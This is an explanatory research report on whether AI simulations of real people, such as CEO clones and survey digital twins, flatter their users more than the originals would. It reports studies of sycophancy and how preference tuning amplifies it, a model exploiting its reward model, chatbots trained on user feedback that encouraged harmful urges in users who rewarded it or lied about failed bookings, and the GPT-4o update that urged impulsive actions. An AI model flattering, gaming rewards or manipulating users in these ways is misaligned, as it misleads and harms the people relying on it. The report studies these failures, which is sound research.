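# Do simulations of specific real people drift toward flattering their users?

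## What a simulation of a real person is, and what flattery by one would be

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. With suitable instructions, it can write as a particular person, such as a chief executive, a dead parent, a survey respondent or an expert reviewer. This report calls such a set-up a simulation, and the real person it copies the original. A simulation built from one person's own survey answers, interviews or messages, usually for research, is called a digital twin.

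Most models used to simulate real people were trained on human approval, and models trained this way tend to agree with their users too readily and praise them too much. A simulation may therefore agree with and praise the user more than the real person would, and the difference may grow the longer people use it.

That would matter at Uber, whose chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* that some of his teams had built a "Dara AI" and present to it as practice for presenting to him. According to Fast Company's *Meet DaraAI*, the engineers won't share the code with him, and it is unclear how they trained it. The practice is useful only if the clone objects where Khosrowshahi would, and he describes Uber under his leadership as "really demanding". If the clone praised every slide, staff would be worse prepared for the real meeting than if they had asked a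 sceptical colleague. Landymore had no evidence when he joked, in *Uber Employees Have Created an AI Clone of Its CEO*, that the clone is there to boost egos. Khosrowshahi's impression is that the decks now reach him "beautifully honed", which, if anything, suggests that the clone finds faults.

Jeremy Allaire, who runs the stablecoin company Circle, gave an AI agent his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications, then let his more than 1,000 employees use it (The Straits Times, *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double*, 2026). An employee could easily mistake the bot's approval of a plan for Allaire's.

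From August 2025, the writing-correction service Grammarly offered paying customers a tool called Expert Review, which gave simulated comments on their drafts under the names of well-known writers, including Stephen King and the journalist Julia Angwin, apparently without asking any of them. Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, announced on 11 March 2026 that it was disabling the tool, and Angwin filed a class action the same day. Her complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), reproduces some of the comments, including "Sharpen the opening" and "Lead with personal stake", which are edits rather than compliments. Angwin objects to the use of her name without consent and to advice that she "may disagree with entirely". Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* (2026) reported that Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra,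 called the experts' criticism valid and said they feared that the tool "misrepresented their voices".

Neither case is evidence of flattery. Nobody has published a comparison of Dara AI with Khosrowshahi, and the dispute over Expert Review was about consent and accuracy.

### How people build a simulation

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes the three main methods developers use to imitate specific individuals in chat. The simplest is a persona prompt, which consists of instructions and facts placed before the conversation to tell the model whom to play. It can be a single line or very long. Park and colleagues put two hours of interview transcript into the prompt, and Toubia and colleagues used the raw text of a 500-question survey.

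Retrieval keeps the person's records in a searchable store instead. Each time the user writes, software finds the relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Wellyanto and colleagues combined this with a persona prompt, using ten years of one author's private messages. A stricter variant leaves the model little room to invent. For example, the philosopher John Kaag recorded 30 hours of commentary on Thoreau's *Walden* for the company Rebind, and he told Times Higher Education that its chatbot draws on that commentary verbatim.

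Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on the person's own texts, which shifts its numerical weights toward that person's way of writing. Wellyanto and colleagues cite an earlier test, the Individual Turing Test, in which fine-tuning captured everyday chat style better, while methods based on retrieval and memory did better on personal opinions and preferences. This matters for flattery because a fine-tuned simulation may have the person's voice without their judgments, and users who recognise the voice have a reason to trust the verdict.

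A persona prompt or a retrieval system does not change the model's weights, so the model keeps whatever habits it acquired in training while it plays the role.

### Preference tuning

A base model has learned only to predict text, so it can continue an angry letter as readily as a kind one. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of instructions and good answers, and then usually apply preference tuning, which pushes the model toward responses that people rate higher.

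A person sees two responses to the same message and picks the better one. People cannot judge every response during training, so developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would judge any new response and score it accordingly. The language model then produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Some developers replace part or all of the human choices with grades from another language model that follows written criteria.

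Training on human ratings doesn't involve checking what a particular person would have said. If raters prefer agreement, the model learns to agree. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded responses in three public sets of human comparisons by how far they validated the user, and found that the preference for validation varied across datasets. In one, where paid workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves, the preferred response was more validating in 35.5% of cases and less validating in 24.9%. The gap was 8.6 points among visitors voting on an open website, and only 1.5 points in a set that sampled annotators across five countries. Much of the preference also concerned true claims, where agreeing is right.

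The human signal is weak, but training repeatedly favours whatever scores higher, and under some conditions this can amplify a small bias. Automated graders may add to that bias. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with grading criteria that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the criteria de-emphasised them.

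### The original as the yardstick

Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising users because it pleases them, whatever the merits. Researchers can't observe a language model's motives, so they usually test whether it agrees with false claims. A popular definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces to Sharma and colleagues, is a tendency to favor responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. Other studies look at whether a model endorses the user's conduct in a personal conflict or supports the user's politics, as *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates factual sycophancy, in which a model first corrects a false claim and then accepts it, from opinion sycophancy, in which it moves from a neutral position to endorsing the user's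 opinion as its own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues refine the usual test by counting agreement only when the context called for correction or resistance.

These are sensible standards for an assistant. For a simulation they give the wrong answer in both directions.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, instructed a model to play three kinds of agreeable character: one who goes along out of warmth, one who flatters for approval, and one who gives way to avoid conflict. Some real people are like this. A simulation of a courtier who praises everything his employer writes ought to praise everything too, and a test that penalizes this as sycophancy is penalizing accuracy. A faithful simulation of a harsh critic who rejects good work along with bad would reject a sound proposal. If it approved the proposal instead, it would be kinder than the person, but the usual test would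 miss this because agreeing with something true is not a fault in an assistant.

The relevant measure is therefore excess agreement, which is how much more a simulation agrees with or praises the user than the real person would in the same situation. If an editor accepts two first drafts in ten and her simulation accepts six of the same ten, the excess is four in ten. If a gentler editor and his simulation both accept eight, there is no excess, even though his simulation accepts more drafts than hers. The excess is negative when a simulation is less approving than the person.

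A simulation's changes of mind should also be judged against the person it copies. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that much apparent sycophancy is a model giving too much weight to information from the conversation. Never revising a view would not be the remedy, because reasonable people change their minds when the evidence is good. Shapira and colleagues judge a revision by the support available at the time. A simulation should also be as hard to persuade as the real person, since people differ widely in how readily they accept a good argument.

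This yardstick is hard to apply because the real person's answer is usually missing. People consult a simulation because the person is busy, absent or dead. In *From Role to Person*, a paper on designing AI stand-ins for colleagues, Andersson and Elmqvist (2026) list three possible explanations when a user doubts a stand-in's answer. The stand-in's model of the person may be wrong, the user may not know the person's real view, or the language model may have failed in a way of its own, for example through sycophancy. Any of the three could explain the same output. This argument comes from design work, not an experiment, but it explains why a user's impression that a simulation "seems right" is weak evidence of its accuracy.

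### Four faults that look alike

A simulation can be too pleasant for different reasons, and a study that measures one may provide no evidence about the others. For example, an analyst might want her firm to open an office in Lisbon and try the idea on a simulation of the finance director. The real director is curt, never praises a draft and thinks a Lisbon office would be a waste of money.

If the simulated director says, "I can see how much care went into this, and I'm so sorry to say no to Lisbon," it gives the real director's verdict but not in the director's manner. This is general kindness, or benevolence bias, which is a tendency to give kinder and more socially approved answers than real people give, whoever the user is. An analyst who opposed Lisbon would get the same warmth. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured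 this bias with survey questions, which involve no user with an opinion to please. On questions about presenting oneself in a socially approved light, all 18 models tested leaned slightly further toward the approved answer than human respondents did. This result doesn't show whether a simulation takes its user's side.

Following the user's view is a separate fault, and tone doesn't reveal it. A simulation can give in to the user while imitating the director's voice perfectly: "Fine, you're right about Lisbon, now stop wasting my time and sign the lease." A second analyst can test for this by arguing against Lisbon and seeing whether the simulation changes its position.

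Sometimes a simulation drops its role and returns to the default persona, the helpful assistant character that a tuned model shows when it has no other role. The simulated director might then say, "Happy to help! Here are five factors to consider when choosing an office location." Because this character is friendly, the simulation will look as if it has begun to flatter, but it will have lost the director's vocabulary, knowledge and priorities as well as the bad temper.

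A simulation can also give a reply that anyone might have given, such as "Strengthen the business case and clarify the costs." This fault is weak individuation. Individuation is how far a simulation differs from other simulations in the ways its original differs from other people. Weak individuation seems to have been a bigger problem in Expert Review than flattery. Jill Walker Rettberg tried it and reported in *grammarly generated fake expert reviews by real scholars* (2026) that each named expert gave "pretty bland, run-of-the-mill advice". One comment, under the name of the games scholar Kishonna Gray, cited the way Gray ties her work to its moment as justification, but proposed little more than adding "In the early 2000s". Rettberg's report covers only one user's trial, but research twins show a similar weakness. Peng and colleagues found in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025)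 that twins captured individuals only minimally better than personas with no personal data.

If individuation is so weak that every simulation gives the same moderately polite reply, copies of harsh people will be too kind and copies of very warm people too cold. A study that simulates only harsh people will find only the excess kindness and may mistake it for flattery.

### What counts as drift

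Drift is a change in a simulation's behaviour, and it can happen on three timescales.

Within a conversation, the simulated finance director might refuse Lisbon at the start and approve it by the twentieth message. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) mentions one test for this in ordinary assistants, SYCON Bench, whose measures "Turn of Flip" and "Number of Flip" concern when and how often a model reverses its position. Real directors also soften over an hour of good arguments, so the simulation is at fault only if it shifts more than the real director would.

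User feedback can make a simulation more flattering over weeks or months, as users rate replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down and a developer trains the next version on those ratings. The same drift can happen without training, for instance if the team that maintains a clone of its boss rewrites the persona prompt whenever the clone's criticism feels unfair. Storing information about the user can also increase flattery. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. They tested assistants, not simulations of real people, so the figure shows only that this pressure toward agreement exists.

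When a company replaces the model underlying a simulation, the simulation changes overnight, even though its prompt and records stay the same. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o because of sycophancy, an episode that *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites. Models from the same company can also differ a great deal. Shapira and colleagues found that when a user asserted an answer that conflicted with the model's own, Claude Opus 5 adopted it in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. An operator who moved a simulation of a stubborn person from Opus to Sonnet to save money could make it pliable. An update need not make a simulation kinder. On survey questions about helping others, Li and colleagues placed GPT-5-mini above the human average and the later GPT-5.4-mini slightly below it.

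Drift is a change over time, so a bias that is present from the first turn and stays the same is not drift. If the simulated finance director likes Lisbon exactly as much a month later as in its first reply, the simulation is wrong about the director but hasn't drifted. To show drift, researchers have to measure the same simulation at least twice. With only a single score averaged over a whole conversation, they can't tell whether the simulation was too agreeable all along or became so.

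## When training on approval makes a model agree more, in theory

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference tuning amplifies raters' liking for agreement, and by how much. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known form of preference tuning. They study assistants that agree with false beliefs, such as the belief that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. They don't study simulations of real people, but their central theorem covers any behaviour that one can score in a response, including approving an office in Lisbon.

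### From comparisons to a reward

To turn raters' choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives each response $y$ to a message $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance that a rater prefers $y$ to another response $y'$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

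Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins about 88%. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

During tuning, the developer also penalises the language model for moving too far from where it started. A number $\beta$ (beta) sets the balance: the larger it is, the more the reward counts and the less the penalty does. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia call the starting point the base policy, but it is usually a model that already follows instructions, so "starting model" is a safer name. If training worked perfectly, the tuned model would produce each response with probability

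$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Tuning reweights the responses the starting model would already give, and the weight grows exponentially with the reward.

Theorem 1 follows from this in a few lines. Let $g$ measure how strongly a response shows some behaviour. The change in its average is

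$$\text{average of } g \text{ after} - \text{average of } g \text{ before} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{start}}\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

The covariance on the right is positive when its two quantities tend to be high together. So training increases agreement if, among the responses the starting model already gives, the agreeable ones carry more weight than the rest, and reduces it if they carry less.

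### A worked example

When a response either agrees or doesn't, the formula becomes simpler. Write $p$ for the share of responses in which the starting model agrees, $m_1$ for the average weight of the agreeing responses and $m_0$ for that of the others. Agreement then changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Suppose a model playing a role agrees with the user 30% of the time, the reward is 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement, and $\beta$ is 1. Each agreeing reply has a weight of $e$, about 2.72, and each disagreeing reply has a weight of 1. The normaliser $Z$ is 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7, or about 1.52. Agreeing replies contribute about 0.82 to that total, so after tuning the role agrees about 54% of the time (0.82 / 1.52). A firmer role that agreed 2% of the time before tuning would rise only to about 5%.

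The difference comes from the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 for the first role and about 0.02 for the second. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia point out that on factual questions, tuning barely changes a model that gives the same answer with high confidence whatever the user thinks. Extending this to simulated people is an inference, but tuning should change a simulation of someone who almost never gives way less than a simulation of someone who could go either way. A simulated courtier also has little room to change, because he already agrees with nearly everything.

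How far firmness protects a character depends on the pressure. Keeping the same rewards and raising $\beta$ gives these rates of agreement:

| Before tuning | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 3$ | $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 29% | 75% |
| 30% | 54% | 90% | 98% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | more than 99% |

Under strong pressure, the firm role also becomes agreeable, and three roles that differed greatly end up much alike. Even at $\beta = 1$, the firm role's approval rate more than doubles, while the 30% role's does not. Someone rehearsing a pitch may not notice three extra approvals in a hundred. But more than half of the simulation's approvals are now spurious, which matters if the real person's approval is valuable because it is so rare.

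These values of $\beta$ don't correspond to any particular product. Only $\beta$ multiplied by the reward gap matters here, so a small gap with strong pressure gives the same result as a large gap with weak pressure.

Strong pressure can also make a model agree less. Because the weights are exponential, a few responses with very high rewards can outweigh many ordinary ones. Suppose the role that agrees 30% of the time earns 5 for one refusal in twenty and 0 for the others. The average refusal earns only 0.25, well below the 1 for agreement, and at $\beta = 0.5$ agreement rises slightly, from 30% to 31%. At $\beta = 1$ it falls to 12%, because the few high-reward refusals now outweigh everything else. If raters enjoy a famous critic's put-downs enough, tuning could make her simulation harsher.

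Some developers use the reward model without changing the language model. They draw $N$ responses, score them and show the user the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-$N$. By Theorem 3, this shifts a behaviour by $N$ times its covariance with $U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the model's own responses that a given response equals or beats on reward. If every agreeing reply outscores every disagreeing one, the user sees disagreement only when all $N$ draws disagree. With four draws, the 30% role appears to agree 76% of the time and the 2% role 8%. With sixteen draws, the figures are over 99% and 28%.

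### How raters' bias gets into the reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia trace the higher reward for agreement to comparisons in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them, since a choice between two agreeing responses can't show whether raters favour agreement or correction. They average the log-odds that the agreeing response wins across these pairs. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, this average equals the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses (Theorem 4). If the fit is imperfect, its sign still determines which kind of response earns more on average, provided the average log-odds is large enough compared with the reward model's error (Theorem 5).

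The reward gap of 1 in the example therefore corresponds to raters who choose the agreeing response 73% of the time, which is a strong bias. If raters split 55 to 45 in favour of agreement, the gap is only 0.2, but at $\beta = 5$ this weak bias produces the same rise from 30% to 54%.

Training on approval could make a model agree less even if raters prefer agreeing responses in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses win 60% of their comparisons, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1%. Agreeing responses still win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is lower than that of the other responses, because the formula gives a very low score to a response that loses so often. This could happen with raters who tolerate mild agreement but detest grovelling.

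Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the person asking, even when they don't share that person's view. They might also share the person's mistake, so the agreeing answer looks correct to them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that this second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies, and that their feedback produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent raters. They did not test this. The conjecture matters for simulations because an employee who tries a plan on a clone of the boss and then rates the reply is rating feedback on their own work.

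### What the experiments measured

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user either included a wrong guess or challenged the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 128 responses, instructing the model to endorse the user's mistake in 64 and correct it in the other 64. Three public reward models then scored the responses.

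On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the reward models gave agreeing with the mistake a higher average score than correcting it. The share was slightly higher after an "Are you sure?" challenge. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had well over ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

A test of what the theory predicts should happen next used a separate language model. As the number of draws in best-of-$N$ grew, that model sided with users' mistakes more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after preference tuning than before it.

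The 30–40% figure is less certain than the test of direction. The two sets of responses came from different instructions, so the agreeing ones may have been more encouraging or more confident, and a reward model may score that style higher whatever the content. The experiment did not control for length or warmth. On most prompts, correction received the higher reward, so the theory doesn't predict that preference tuning makes models more sycophantic on every prompt.

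The theorem describes what tuning adds to the starting model but doesn't cover how agreeable that model already was, which helps to reconcile it with evidence that seems to contradict it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three open model families through their training and found that preference tuning raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already there after the models had learned from example answers. The origin may also differ by type of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that every base model deferred to claims in the prompt, but that dropping an answer when the user objects mostly appears later in training.

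### Whether the effect carries over to a role

The theory treats every prompt separately, as if training had adjusted the model's responses to each one. But developers tune mostly on conversations with an assistant, and few of those begin with instructions to play a curt finance director. The effect of tuning on the director therefore depends on how the model generalises, which the formula doesn't predict. Only experiments can show whether the habit of agreeing spreads to every character the model plays or stays with the default persona, leaving the director as stubborn as before.

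The theory would apply more directly to simulations of real people if the model were tuned on role-play itself, but it would then be unclear whether agreement earns a higher reward than disagreement. A rater who can see that the character is supposed to be stubborn may prefer the reply where he refuses, and tuning would then make him refuse more.

Meta has tuned models in this way. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model behind the characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators saw the character's description and ranked replies by how engaging they were. In a separate exercise, they mildly challenged the model and marked replies that broke character. Meta also selected training examples partly by using signals from live users, such as whether they kept chatting or gave a thumbs-up.

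Over successive versions, the characters followed their descriptions more closely and became more cheerful. The share of replies that violated the character's instructions fell from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth. On a broader set of prompts, it fell from about 27% to 16% over all 15 versions. Over the same versions, replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and cooperative replies rose from under 60% to over 80%.

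That is a reason to doubt that good role-keeping rules out flattery, although it isn't evidence of flattery. Nie and colleagues counted a reply as cooperative if the model was willing to help and didn't refuse needlessly. They did not measure agreement with users' opinions. They also did not compare the characters with real people, so the extra cheerfulness may have fit many of the descriptions.

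Their twelfth version also shows where the idealised theory stops applying. The reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, yet one of Meta's two measures of engagement fell by 2.9% and the other hardly moved. Emoji use spiked around the same version. The model had begun to exploit errors in the reward model. The theorems rule this out by assuming that the reward model has unlimited data.

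### A penalty for agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose a remedy that leaves the rest of the reward alone. During tuning, the developer subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of any response that agrees with a user's false belief. Theorem 6 gives the smallest amount that stops tuning from increasing agreement:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the worked example, $\lambda$ is 1, equal to the bonus for agreement, and the two roles stay at 30% and 2%. The resulting model is the closest to what ordinary tuning would have produced among all models that agree no more than the starting model. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the paper also derives a version with a single penalty for all prompts.

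This part of the paper is theoretical, and no model was trained with the penalty. The penalty requires software that can reliably detect agreement, which is difficult when a reply hints at approval or avoids the issue. A model trained to score well would also learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

The penalty has a further problem when the model is simulating a real person. It keeps tuning from making the model agree more often than the starting model did, whereas a faithful simulation should agree no more often than the real person. If the starting model, playing the finance director, approves 30% of proposals and the real director approves 10%, the penalty keeps the simulation at 30%, which is 20 points too high. If the real person is instead a generous mentor who would approve 60%, ordinary tuning would have raised his simulation from 30% to 54%, close to the true rate, but the penalty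 keeps it at 30%.

The same algebra can be used to find the penalty that makes a simulation agree as often as the real person would. That penalty is 2.35 for the director and −0.25 for the mentor, which is a small bonus for agreeing. No single setting suits both, and to calculate either one the developer must already know how often the real person would say yes. The restriction to false beliefs is also hard to apply, because a proposal to open an office in Lisbon is neither true nor false.

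### Learning from live users

Paid raters judge replies to other people's messages, but when a developer trains on thumbs-up clicks or emoji, the raters are the users whom the replies flattered or contradicted. If the conjecture about people who rate replies to their own messages is right, this kind of feedback is the most likely to reward agreement.

Meta tested training on user approval with its assistant, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a "love" reaction, a heart that users leave on about one message in a thousand. They tuned three versions of a model, giving this prediction no, moderate or heavy weight alongside the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight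 and 28% with the heavy one, while helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively.

The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they did not get longer. They also included more goodbyes. People often leave a heart as they end a chat, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the moderate weight and 2.8% with the heavy one. With the heavy weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.

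Theorem 1 explains this result. Tuning increases whatever correlates with high reward in the model's existing replies, which can be farewells as easily as compliments. For simulations, the loss of questions may matter more than the added farewells. If a clone of an inquisitive manager stops asking questions, it has become easier to please even if it never agrees with anything false, so a test that measures only agreement would miss the change.

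Role-play and conversations with characters were among the uses where love reactions rose most, along with relationship support and casual chat. These first two are the closest the study comes to simulated people. Han and colleagues measured tone and reactions, so their results are evidence that the model became kinder in general, but they don't show that it took users' side more often.

In an earlier paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, and some of them gave high ratings when it encouraged those urges. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character in the conversation and encouraged their urges, while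 giving everyone else sensible advice.

This model scored no differently on standard sycophancy tests than it had before training. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Filtering out bad conversations often helped, but in another setting, a chatbot that had been lying about failed bookings learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Williams and colleagues did not use real users, and they chose settings where they expected trouble, so their experiment shows what such training can do but not how common the effect is. Similar training might lead a clone to match its original with most of the staff and flatter only the few who reward flattery. Its excess agreement, averaged over everyone, would then look negligible.

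The best-documented case from a real product is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing it in ChatGPT on 25 April, saw over the weekend that something was wrong, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began a full rollback on Monday the 28th. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the model went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

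The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user feedback probably added to the shift. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the causes.

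The explanation does fit the theory, in which training pushes a model toward whichever response earns more total reward. In an invented example, correcting a mistaken user earns 1 point more than agreeing under the main reward, but 2 points less under a reward based on users' clicks. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, correcting scores 0.1 higher overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, agreeing scores 0.2 higher, so further tuning pushes the model toward agreement. A modest change to the training recipe could therefore reverse a model's behaviour within one release.

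Anyone who maintains a simulation could make the same mistakes OpenAI made in testing. None of the tests it ran before release checked for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI followed the users' judgment. Their approval couldn't have exposed the fault, because people tend to rate a model highly when it flatters them. Both OpenAI statements concern ChatGPT's ordinary personality and give no figures for role-play, so they don't show how a simulation running on GPT-4o that weekend would have behaved.

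## Digital twins tested in surveys against the people they copy

The largest comparisons between simulations and the people they copy use surveys. A person and their digital twin answer the same new questions. Researchers can then compare each of the twin's answers with the real person's, which is usually unavailable. If a twin is more trusting or more generous than the person, the comparison should show it, provided the questions touch on those traits.

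### Allowing for people who contradict themselves

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 American adults from two-hour voice interviews with an AI interviewer. They tested the twins mainly on the General Social Survey, which asks about politics, religion, family and confidence in institutions. The first version of the paper, which used GPT-4o, reported 85% accuracy. Three of the researchers later founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people and has raised $100 million, according to Peng and colleagues.

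The 85% is a normalised score, not the share of answers the twins got right. People answer surveys inconsistently, so Park and colleagues asked participants the same questions again two weeks later and divided the twins' accuracy by the rate at which participants matched their own earlier answers. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the twin matches 68%, the normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 85%.

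This test-retest normalisation is fair in principle, since a twin can't be expected to predict answers that people give almost at random, but it also makes high scores easy to get. Park and colleagues have since rerun their twins on a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The first column below gives their results, and the other two are calculated from it.

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched | Share of retest rate | Share of the way from most common answer to retest |
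|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% | below zero |
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most popular answer scores 75% without any knowledge of the individual. The interview gets the twin halfway from that baseline to the person's own consistency, which is a real achievement but sounds less impressive than 87%.

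A twin's accuracy can also exceed the retest rate. Suppose a person gives their settled view on a yes/no question 90% of the time and the opposite answer the other 10%. Their answers on two occasions will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a twin that always gave the settled view would match 90% of their answers.

In *Database Report*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) presented Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and money. Twins built from it matched held-out answers with about 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers when asked again. Peng and colleagues point out that this first test didn't compare the twins with simpler predictors, such as a model given only a person's age, sex and politics. It therefore couldn't show how much of the 88% came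 from more detailed information about each person.

A twin can also score well and still be a poor likeness. In Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next*, a journalist interviewed by Park's system compares meeting the resulting twin to looking in a funhouse mirror.

### The Columbia mega-study

In a 2026 *Science Advances* paper, Peng and colleagues, a group of 23 social scientists mostly at Columbia University, compared digital twins with the people they copy. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, on subjects that included hiring algorithms, online privacy, political donations and the sharing of misinformation, and 1,784 people took part. The twins ran on GPT-4.1. Each received its person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text, and then the same questionnaire the person had completed, in the same randomly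 assigned version.

The group preregistered the studies, which means that they fixed in public, before collecting the data, what they would measure. They listed 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article. For each one they scored accuracy by distance:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|\text{person's answer} - \text{twin's answer}|}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. A second measure, computed for each outcome, is the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. It is high if people who gave higher answers have twins that also gave higher answers.

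| What the model received | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers score 0.629 because they are seldom at the opposite end of the scale from the person's real answers. The full twins, built from more than 500 of the person's answers, scored 0.119 higher than random answers, but a model that knew nothing about the person scored 0.105 higher. The full twins scored only 0.002 higher than twins given 14 facts about the person, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

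The twins look better when measured by correlation, which was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes and clearly higher with the full record than with demographics alone. The average correlation was still weak at 0.197, about the same as between height and intelligence.

Not all of this weakness comes from the model. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal data, plus up to 650 other participants' answers to the question it had to predict, and its correlation still stayed below 0.29. Much of how people answer a new question can't be predicted from their old answers, or at least not from the ones used here.

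Twins' errors are also hard to predict. Peng and colleagues asked 68 experts, mainly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments for both people and twins. The experts' range of predictions included the true effect for people in all five cases, but missed the effect for twins in three.

### Why accuracy and correlation come apart

Peng and colleagues explain the difference with an example of two people with similar demographics who rate how much they lack control over their lives. One answers 2 out of 7 and the other 4. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, which is one point off for each person. Twins built from the full record might answer 3 and 5, which is no more accurate but puts the two people in the right order. In the real data, the full record similarly raised the correlation on one question about lack of control from 0.105 to 0.555, but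 raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

Both twins in the second pair are wrong in the same direction. If the question had been "How good is this proposal?", both would have been one point too generous, and the correlation would still have been perfect. Correlation can't detect generosity that every twin shares. Accuracy falls equally whether a twin is too generous or too harsh, so it doesn't show which error occurred.

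Excess kindness would show up in the direction of the average difference between the twins' answers and the people's. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' mean answer differed from the people's by 0.352 standard deviations on a typical outcome, and that the difference was statistically clear for 105 of the 164 outcomes. These figures leave out the direction of the differences, which has to come from individual questions.

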